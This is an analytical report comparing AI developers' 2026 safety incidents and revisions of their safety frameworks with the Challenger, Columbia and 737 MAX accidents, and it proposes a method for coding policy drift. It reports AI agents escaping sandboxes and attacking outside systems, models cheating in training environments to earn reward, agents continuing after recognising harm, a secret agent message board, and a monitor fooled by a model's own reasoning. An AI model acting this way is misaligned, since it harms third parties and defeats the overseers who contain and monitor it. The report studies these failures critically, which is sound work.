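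Anthropic also points out in the assessment that it had already described milder forms of both behaviours in its published model reports, and that the incidents were not "categorically new failure modes". Shuttle managers were reassured by a similar observation when they classed new damage as "in-family". Anthropic instead says the incidents changed its view of how much harm these known faults could do. But before the incidents, it had recorded the faults and continued testing models with little live monitoring.

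Anthropic's training process provides more direct evidence of people explaining warnings away. By spring 2026, the company was producing training environments, the practice tasks on which models learn, faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged some as flawed, and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms. Anthropic thinks such flaws, which let a model earn rewards by cheating, may have contributed to the breaches.

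Yet Anthropic had also acted on such warnings before any breach became public. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of cheating. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for repair. These steps are better evidence of a working safety process than anything the company did after July, because no scandal had forced it to act.

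### Stopping and starting again

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI shut down the family of models most involved and stopped all training of the main model. In August it paused some of its other training and, as Axios reported, delayed the release of Astra. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. By the end of August it had restarted the evaluations and most of the training, but kept some environments closed until someone could review them by hand.

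NASA grounded the shuttle after both of its accidents, so a company's pause after a public breach reveals little about how it treats the warnings beforehand. A change in OpenAI's procedures is more informative. Its safety, security and research teams now have 30 minutes after a serious alert to establish that it is a false alarm, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot be sure. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas on 27 June the evaluation carried on because nobody saw a need to stop it.

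In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The breach was far smaller than July's, but OpenAI contained it and paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which would put the start of the pause at about 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. If that date is right, OpenAI waited more than two weeks before pausing, but it may be a misprint for 20 September.

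OpenAI also restarted evaluations more carefully in September than it had in July, when it repaired the known flaws and resumed within two days. Before resuming in September, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they used to get out.

Outsiders have not confirmed that the repairs are good enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had checked this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents,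 according to the same report. The company's public accounts describe only a few of these cases in any detail, so it is hard to know how many warnings there were before July, or how many OpenAI noticed at the time.

### Alignment, security or organization

AI safety researchers have mostly seen these incidents as alignment failures, because the agents did things their developers would never have wanted. Wijk and colleagues found agents that recognized the attack on Hugging Face as outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last, in a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence.

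Anthropic's experiments support this view. The company reran its worst incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the systems under attack were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

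Security specialists have focused more on neglected precautions. OpenAI had given many agents the same login to a shared service, and Anthropic admits it was largely relying on a single layer of defence. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the cybersecurity research firm IANS, emphasizes gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Both companies partly agree. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, and OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

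Isolation alone cannot solve the problem, however. In separate tests, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access, and both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorized actions online. The institute had not told the agents exactly how they could use the internet, which OpenAI says may have contributed. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

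The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor try to combine the two positions in an essay for their publication, AI as Normal Technology. They call the incidents primarily a security story but deny that controlling AI agents is a solved problem. They argue that OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face breach with known methods of control, and that existing norms of organizational governance would have prevented it too. In their view, the company was not organized to make sure people used these methods. They also admit they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

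Their organizational diagnosis best explains the weeks before the breach. Better-aligned agents would not have attacked anyone, and tighter security would have slowed the agents down. But on 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring tool worked and its responders understood much of what they saw, yet the evaluation continued. The diagnosis is less useful as a guide to the future, because even a well-run company can stop only what it detects. In September, after two months of security work, OpenAI's agents found new ways out.

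Broken tests also contributed. The evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that every task has a solution.

### Rehberger's warning

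Security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term to AI in December 2025, weeks before the earliest of these breaches. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, as quoted by Willison (2025), he argued that companies were treating the output of unpredictable models as reliable and letting it trigger consequential actions. He wrote that because this usually goes well, companies gradually relax or skip human oversight and mistake "the absence of a successful attack" for strong security.

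Two later events fit his argument closely because both involved trusting a model's account of itself. Anthropic first classified its incidents based on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. When the company later tested one of its new automated monitors on the Mythos 5 records, the monitor missed the attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

In other ways, the events do not fit. Willison cites Rehberger in a discussion of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read, but no outside attacker directed the agents in these breaches. The developers also did not trust the agents in the way he describes. They had put the agents in sandboxes, which they trusted too much.

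There is also little sign that oversight of these tests had weakened over time. Anthropic writes that its security work in the spring "missed" evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. It seems the company never took this precaution, rather than giving it up after a run of good luck. Rehberger's explanation would require evidence that Anthropic had watched its first cyber evaluations, in February 2025, more closely than the ones that went wrong.

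## Measuring cumulative change in AI safety frameworks

Outsiders cannot check how closely a company once watched its tests, but safety frameworks are public, so anyone who keeps the old versions can measure how much they have changed. Someone who compares each version only with the previous one can miss how much small revisions add up. If a company raises a limit by 10 percent in each of five revisions, each comparison shows a 10 percent change, but the final limit is 61 percent looser than the original (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61).

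Anthropic's records make that narrower comparison easier. In version 3.4 of its scaling policy, Anthropic promises to log how each version differs from the previous one. Its page of policy updates also lists redlines, copies with every change marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for the two major rewrites, versions 2.0 and 3.0.

### A coding method

Most commitments in these frameworks are not numbers, so measuring drift means classifying changes in wording. Barkett and colleagues propose coding the direction of successive revisions, though they leave the work to future researchers. A workable procedure has six steps:

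1. Save every version of the framework, along with its appendices, changelogs and any separate document the company uses to comply with the law.
2. Fix the baseline for each commitment at the first version that contains it.
3. Split the text into separate commitments, each of which the company could keep or break on its own.
4. Code every change as tighter, looser, clarified or removed, comparing it with the baseline as well as the previous version.
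5. Record the date and the company's stated reason.
6. Log exceptions and interpretations that change what a commitment requires while its wording stays the same.

A coder who skipped the sixth step would have found nothing when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Google upgraded Deep Think or xAI released a coding model that failed the company's honesty limit, because none of these companies changed its framework at the time. Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 had not crossed a research threshold also belongs in the log, since it showed how much doubt the company would accept. Anthropic's Risk Reports now make this step easier because each must discuss noteworthy departures from the protections described in the previous one.

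Coders should classify each change by comparing the two versions, not by adopting the company's own label. Anthropic wrote in its changelog for version 2.0 that it had "clarified" which attackers its ASL-3 security covered. But version 2.0 excluded some insiders and version 1.0 had excluded none, so the change counts as a loosening.

### Eight commitments at Anthropic

The table applies the method to eight of Anthropic's commitments. Each entry describes the change from the version before.

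| Commitment | Version 2.0 (2024) | Versions 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Unchanged | Unchanged | Looser: depends on competitors |
| Test models at least every three months | Looser: six months | Unchanged | Little change: reports every three to six months |
| Build a sixfold safety margin into tests | Removed: informal forecasts instead | – | – |
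| Establish whether a model has crossed a threshold | Tighter: a positive case that it has not, instead of preset tests | Unchanged | Looser: research threshold met if Anthropic determines that it is |
| Protect model weights from insiders | Looser: some state-backed insiders excluded | Looser: more insiders excluded | Unchanged |
| Define each safety level by the time a model reaches the one below | Unchanged | Removed | – |
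| Obtain outside checks | Tighter: compliance check about once a year | Unchanged | Tighter: outside review of some Risk Reports |
| Protect staff who report violations | Tighter | Unchanged | Tighter: more ways to report |

The fourth row includes an easily missed change in the burden of proof. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it had strong evidence otherwise. Under version 3.4, it considers the threshold for automated research met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold. The wording therefore no longer points towards stronger safeguards when the evidence is unclear.

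One way to score the table is to give each commitment +1 if it is now tighter than its baseline, −1 if it is looser or gone, and 0 if Anthropic has only clarified it. Two careful coders could still disagree about three of the eight rows.

A strict coder would mark three commitments as looser, namely the safety margin, the test for crossing a threshold, and the promise to define levels in advance. A lenient coder could call the change to the margin a clarification, because Anthropic says the science of evaluation cannot yet support a precise one. The change to the promise could also count as a clarification, because Anthropic replaced it with a promise to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. The lenient coder would mark the test as tighter, because a Risk Report that explains the company's reasoning may be more demanding than the preset tests of 2023.

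| Weighting | Strict coder | Lenient coder |
|---|---|---|
| All eight commitments count equally | −4 | 0 |
| The pause counts five times | −8 | −4 |
| Outside checks and staff protection count three times each | 0 | +4 |

The same eight rows can therefore show anything from a marked loosening to a modest tightening, depending on the weights. Each weighting is defensible. The pause commitment was the one that would have stopped a dangerous model, but outside checks and staff who can speak freely may be what makes a company keep its other promises. A coder can also introduce weights without noticing at the third step. For example, splitting the pause into one commitment about training and another about release doubles its influence on the total.

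The rows on which both coders agree are more useful than the total. Both coders find the pause, the testing interval and insider security looser than at the start, and outside checks and staff protection tighter. On this evidence, Anthropic has relaxed limits on its own conduct while making that conduct easier for others to examine. But these eight commitments all changed, and they come from a much longer policy, so they cannot show how much of it stayed the same. A proper study would have at least two people code the whole policy separately, with the weights fixed in advance, and would publish their disagreements.

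### What existing trackers can see

The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard comes closest to this method. It tracks both changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them, so it can catch an exception that a company makes without changing its policy's text. Gallagher sorts its findings by whether companies evaded, ignored or changed their rules. Watchtower shares a weakness with accident investigations, because Gallagher writes that commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with releasing a model but does not count the releases on which they held. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results would belong in that count.

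METR, which helped introduce the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, compares what they contain. Its first comparison, in August 2024, covered three companies. METR (2025) extended it to twelve in March, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) updated it in December. The December edition quotes the policies side by side and checks them for nine elements. All twelve policies describe safeguards for released models, nine set capability thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development.

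This helps show what a policy lacks, but it is a poor way to notice a policy weakening. Anthropic could exclude more insiders from its security standard without affecting METR's entry for the security of model weights. A more serious example is Anthropic's promise to pause development. The December edition counts Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. Two months later, Anthropic made that promise depend on competitors, but it kept some conditions for a delay, so a future edition could still count it.

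In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) measured how strong commitments were as well as whether they were present. They scored the same number of frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall is in things that at least one competitor already promises to do.

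Stelling and colleagues found that no company scored as much as 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. This is their most important finding for measuring drift because, as they point out, an explicit tolerance makes later weakening visible. If a company says it will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of some disaster each year, anyone can see when it changes the figure to 1 in 1,000. If it promises only to keep risk "acceptable", it can make the same tenfold increase without changing the wording of its framework.

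They also found commitments that had weakened between versions without a clear justification. They write that outsiders cannot easily distinguish such weakening from legitimate adaptation without a changelog and stated reasons. They acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement and that a written promise may not match what a company does. An overall score can also hide a large change. If all 65 criteria counted equally, a company that stopped meeting one entirely would lose at most about 1.5 percentage points, and modest improvements elsewhere could offset that loss.

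A panel of reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assessed change over time more directly. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development near dangerous thresholds, which it called "moving the goalposts." The wording covers quite different cases. OpenAI's framework still contained an instruction to halt development at its Critical level, though the condition for resuming was easier to meet than in 2023. A table with a separate row for each company's commitment would have shown the difference.

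### Learning or drift

Even a perfect record of changes would not show why they happened. To distinguish learning from drift, Barkett and colleagues would check whether revisions follow safety information or competitive events. They also predict that drift would make procedures more permissive and clauses about competitors more firmly established, while learning would produce thresholds that are "qualified or strengthened."

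The prediction about competitors is the more useful of the textual predictions. Anthropic's clause about competitors began as a footnote and now shapes the whole policy, which is consistent with drift. As a check, however, version 3.4 requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a Risk Report if a comparison with other companies' risks plays a major role in the decision to proceed. The prediction about thresholds is too broad to help much. Almost any change to a threshold would count as learning, since a company can "qualify" a threshold by making it harder to reach.

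The timing test needs a comparison with chance because competitive events are common in AI. Suppose rivals launch an average of two major models a month, at random times. The chance that at least one launch falls in the 30 days before any given revision is about 86.5 percent (1 − e⁻²), even if the company ignores its rivals. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, and the chance that all eight revisions would follow a launch within 30 days is about 31 percent (0.865⁸).

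For a fair test, researchers would therefore need to list competitive and safety events before looking at the revisions. The people coding the revisions should not know which events came before them. Researchers would also need to know when a company decided on a change and what it knew at the time, but the public usually learns only when the new version takes effect. They would also need many more revisions than any one company has made, so they would have to combine revisions from companies with different policies and different habits of announcing changes.

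Some events also belong on both lists. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connects the rewrite to the breach and to Astra's approach to a critical cyber threshold. The breach is plainly safety information. But a model nearing a threshold is both more dangerous and closer to being restricted by the rules, so the company has a safety reason and a commercial reason to revise them at the same time. The same difficulty arises with Anthropic, which narrowed its insider standard eight days before it first applied ASL-3. In such cases the direction of the change is better evidence than its date, because new evidence of danger should not normally lead a company to require less protection.

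Barkett and colleagues suggest also using accounts from people who have left AI developers, including former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike. These accounts could provide details missing from the published versions, such as when staff first discussed a change. But people who resign over safety are more likely than their former colleagues to think that standards have fallen, so their dates and documents would be more useful than their overall judgments.

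### Laws, audits and evaluators

California's SB 53 makes part of this record compulsory. The law, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new text and a justification. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires companies to publish and follow safety frameworks.

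The law requires a dated justification for every material change, which is the information that Stelling and colleagues found missing. But the justification doesn't have to be a good one, and Gallagher notes that nothing in these laws prevents a company from weakening its commitments. The requirement may also not cover the most important commitments. Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the scaling policy. If only the compliance document counts as the company's legal framework, Anthropic can loosen the scaling policy without having to justify the change, though it has voluntarily published reasons.

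California is still working out how to check what companies tell it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the state's law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. A year after the law passed, they still consider it an open question how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They also say California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

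Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits in SB 315. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, these audits assess whether a company follows its own framework, but not whether the framework is adequate. Such an audit would be good at finding exceptions to the rules but could easily miss a gradual loosening of them, because looser rules are easier to follow. An auditor would have found that Anthropic's late round of tests in 2024 breached its three-month deadline, but the same tests would have met the six-month deadline that replaced it.

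Under a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, licensed auditors would also judge adequacy. Transformer reported in June that the draft would not force companies to follow the auditors' recommendations, though a congressional aide said the final bill would. The draft would also block states from regulating AI model development for three years. Transformer doubted that the bill would pass.

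Gallagher would stop companies from setting their own standards. She compares the present system with financial auditing, in which an independent board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom she cites, thinks AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. A specialist board could revise its rules more quickly than a legislature. Its main advantage for measuring drift would be that a company could no longer change the baseline by itself.

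The last of these checks depends on companies letting outsiders in. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Anthropic has given outsiders at least some access. A hostile article in The Blaze, *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), reports that METR agreed to spend eight weeks, possibly longer, investigating the four cases in which Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems. METR's November study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating also relied on sensitive company data.

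Both investigations covered specific questions. A permanent evaluator inside a company could see exceptions as they happened and compare a draft policy with the original before the draft took effect. It is unclear whether either company has such an evaluator. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy allows the company to publish a new version on the day it takes effect. The policy provides for outside reviewers, but they assess the company's Risk Reports, and their list of topics does not include whether the policy itself has become looser.

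## Whether the AI record matches the accident pattern

Barkett and colleagues believe their paper, published in September 2026, is the first to apply Vaughan's idea to leading AI developers at length. They draw four mechanisms of drift from Challenger, the 737 MAX and the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and argue that all four now operate at once in AI development. Their evidence is much better for some mechanisms than for others.

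### Four mechanisms

For production pressure, they point to competition among a handful of companies and to rivalry between the United States and China. Few people would dispute either. But they also claim that the burden of proof has already shifted to those who argue for caution, as it did at NASA. They cite four works for this, three of them published between 2014 and 2018, before any developer had a safety framework. Works that early can't show that the burden has shifted, though they can explain why it might. The companies' own decisions are mixed evidence. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it could not rule out a danger, while OpenAI treated its uncertainty about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy as a reason to require fewer safeguards.

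False assurance means treating good test scores and uneventful releases as proof of safety. Barkett and colleagues argue that each generation of models released without catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. They cite the Hugging Face breach and research on the limits of benchmarks. The breach is good evidence that tests can miss dangerous behaviour, but it does not show that anyone had relaxed a limit because earlier releases went well. When AI companies have explained looser rules, they have mostly cited rivals, measurement problems or a new view of how harm would happen, whereas NASA's main argument about foam was that the shuttle had always come back.

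The paper's evidence for structural secrecy is the separation of safety teams from product teams and the public departures of safety researchers. A researcher who resigns after arguing with the company's leaders is a poor example, because the leaders heard the warning. OpenAI's account of summer 2026 is a better example, because two groups of staff had seen the agents' secret message board before the leaders responsible for incidents knew about it.

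Barkett and colleagues consider the erosion of independent oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four. The expertise needed to check developers builds up inside the companies, which also enforce their own rules. This is a serious weakness, but it is mostly not erosion, because AI developers never had a regulator that certified their models, whereas the FAA handed over checks it had once kept for itself. OpenAI did drop a promise of independent audits in 2025, but outsiders' access has otherwise tended to grow. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators embedded in the company.

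Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof." The same resignations and policy revisions would also fit organizations that are learning under difficult conditions, and a full record of drift exists only after a disaster. They also grant that an AI model's faults are harder to inspect than an O-ring's, and that AI developers are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. They reply that awareness does not help while the organization's structure stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

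They also question the concept itself, writing that AI has no mature safety standard, so practices that would look deviant in an older industry become the standard. If that is right, a company with poor tests may be dangerous without having drifted from any standard. The companies' safety frameworks do provide a baseline, but it covers only what each company chose to promise.

### Ten decisions compared

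The table applies the five questions for judging a changed limit to the four accidents and to six decisions by AI developers.

| Case | Written limit | Main reason for relaxing it | Standard of comparison | Who decided | Announced or temporary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | No O-ring erosion | Tests and safe flights | Worst damage seen or predicted | NASA's booster managers and headquarters | Inside NASA; renewed each flight |
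| Columbia | No foam debris | Safe flights | Past damage | Shuttle managers | Inside NASA; no expiry |
| Davis-Besse | No vessel leakage; inspection by 31 December | Low estimated risk; cost, according to the Inspector General | Chance of an accident before February | Independent regulator | Explained a year later; fixed end date |
| 737 MAX | MCAS moves stabilizer 0.6 degrees | Poor handling at low speed | Old hazard rating | Boeing, partly on the FAA's behalf | Not to pilots; no expiry |
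| Anthropic, insider security (2025) | Only highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders excluded | New view of how harm would happen | Previous version | Anthropic | Published; no expiry |
| Anthropic, pause promise (2026) | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Rivals; ambiguous tests | Original promise | Anthropic | Published; no expiry |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex (2026) | Misalignment safeguards | Narrow reading of the rule | OpenAI's own reading | OpenAI | In the safety report; no expiry |
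| OpenAI, hacking evaluation (June 2026) | Agents stay in sealed environments | Not published | Unknown | Staff on call | Disclosed after the breach |
| Google, Deep Think (2026) | New assessment after a material improvement | Old assessment, then unspecified new tests | Older model | Google | Explained when asked |
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 (2025) | Dishonesty rate below 50% | Expected use | None given | xAI | Score published, exemption not |

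The AI cases resemble the shuttle in who made the decisions but differ sharply in how public those decisions were. Outsiders could not read NASA's flight reviews, but anyone could read Anthropic's new policy and argue with it. Reviewers at GovAI first reacted rather negatively to the loss of the pause promise but later viewed the change more favorably, partly because they thought an honest, limited promise was better than one the company would not keep. Companies have been less open about exceptions than about revisions. Google explained itself only after a watchdog asked, and xAI never acknowledged that its model had failed to meet the limit.

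The limits also differ in how precisely they can be measured. NASA's engineers recorded erosion in thousandths of an inch, but nobody has a comparable unit for how nearly a model can replace a researcher. People can therefore gradually become more lenient about what counts as crossing a threshold without changing its wording. The xAI limit could be measured precisely, so its breach was obvious.

OpenAI has since proposed that the industry base thresholds partly on another number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The company will also publish its own progress on perplexity, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A model that predicts text better is not necessarily more dangerous in any particular way, but if a company relaxed a limit set in perplexity, everyone could see by how much.

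The argument from competitors has no real equivalent in the accident cases. Boeing was racing Airbus, but it could not claim that delaying the MAX would make other aircraft more dangerous. According to GovAI, this argument changed Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, the company started with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Under the new policy, Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match any rival's more effective protections at comparable cost, so competitors can raise its standards as well as lower them.

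No AI model has caused a catastrophe on the scale that the frameworks describe. The Hugging Face breach was serious, but it does not show which of the loosened limits would matter in a disaster. The AI cases are therefore harder to judge than the accidents, though hindsight distorts judgments of them somewhat less.

### What former staff have described

Accounts from inside the companies could show whether practice changed while the documents stayed the same. Barkett and colleagues name three former OpenAI employees, Jan Leike, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, and write that several accounts by departing researchers describe standards eroding over releases in which nothing visibly went wrong.

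In his best-known statement, written when he resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, Leike said that safety had for some years been losing ground there to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He described a decline over time, but he blamed commercial priorities rather than comfort from past success. Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that security "was not prioritized" while he was there (Broadband Breakfast, 2024, *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management*). That could mean security had declined or that it had always been weak.

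Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, came closer to describing drift. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports his testimony to the New York City Council in October, a month after he left Anthropic. He said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore." The word "anymore" implies that people once checked more carefully and stopped as they came to trust the models. If so, this is the gradual loss of oversight that Rehberger described. Coxon's remark as reported gives no figures or dates, but company records of how much code people reviewed, and when, could confirm the decline.

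Kokotajlo told the same hearing that the industry was unusually likely to think it had solved a safety problem when it had only applied "duct tape that will fall off later." He said the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had "reasonable-looking scores" on their alignment tests. But he had resigned from OpenAI in 2024, so he was an informed outsider on this point.

Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, gave the council a more specific account. He had sent the company's chief executive 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures for a deal with the Pentagon. The chief executive passed them to two senior policy staff, who, Turner said, did not finish evaluating them before Google signed. In his account, a deadline took priority over a safety proposal, but the case involved a military contract rather than a capability threshold.

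How an organization treats people who raise concerns also matters, because an organization that silences them will notice fewer problems. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said the company told him only that it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

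OpenAI replied that all three had repeatedly broken its rules on sensitive information, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, the company said it "strongly" agreed with their safety recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even if the dismissals were justified, staff who do not know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may become more reluctant to talk to evaluators. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer pointed to "strong internal policies" against retaliation at the council hearing, but had not taken part in the decision to dismiss the three.

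Current employees are worried too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Some wanted training to stop, while others thought the problems were fixable, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company might hold back releases even at a cost, and an OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. In July, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies had signed a public letter calling for a slowdown.

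This much open alarm fits poorly with a simple account of drift, in which insiders come to see the danger as normal. But it does not rule drift out, since Thiokol's engineers were deeply worried about the O-rings in 1985 and kept recommending launches.

### Four explanations

If drift explains the AI record, we would expect companies to have relaxed their limits in small steps, compared each step with the last, and sincerely believed that little had changed. Among the written policies, Anthropic's security standard for insiders fits this pattern best. It excluded a narrow group of employees in 2024 and a much broader one in 2025, in a revision the company called minor. But those are only two steps, and Anthropic did not argue that the absence of thefts had proved its security adequate. OpenAI's decision to let its hacking evaluation continue on 27 June could be a stronger case, but only if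 the staff on call had come to regard such escapes as normal.

If an organization is learning, its changes should follow safety information and often make the rules stricter. The best example came after the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI told staff to pause an activity if they could not quickly show that a serious alert was false. NASA also became more careful after Challenger, so OpenAI will have shown that it learned only if it still follows the rule once the breach is no longer news.

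A third possibility is that companies deliberately renegotiate their promises because of competition. If so, the changes should be large and openly argued, with rivals as the stated reason, and the company should accept the old limit again if everyone else has to. Anthropic's version 3.0 fits this pattern closely. GovAI saw three choices for the company: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception for careless rivals, or drop it openly. GovAI preferred dropping it openly because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk its own models added.

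In its analysis of version 3.0, GovAI also complained that Anthropic was not pressing for regulation as hard as its own argument implied it should. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would require audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. OpenAI said in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost." This explanation predicts both positions, but the companies risk little by taking them while no such law exists.

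The least charitable explanation is that the companies never meant their promises to bind them. If so, we would expect them to drop a promise the first time it became inconvenient, quietly if possible. xAI's honesty limit fits this explanation best, since within days the company released a model that failed it, and later removed the number. Some evidence supports this explanation for Anthropic too. GovAI's reviewers had already thought the company was unlikely to really pause, and they write that it failed to correct people who believed the promise was binding.

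But Anthropic has also done work that a company with no intention of keeping its word would have avoided, such as building its ASL-3 protections. The six-week training delay it announced in November is harder to assess. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. Its writer still believes the schedule changed in some way, because Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

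Deliberate renegotiation best explains the largest change in the AI record, and drift explains some of the smaller ones. A deliberate decision can also become part of a drift. NASA's 1983 waiver for the booster joint was signed and gave a reason, but it became part of a drift because NASA used it as the starting point for later decisions. Similarly, if Anthropic judges its next revision only against version 3.4, it will no longer count the pause it promised in 2023 as something it gave up.
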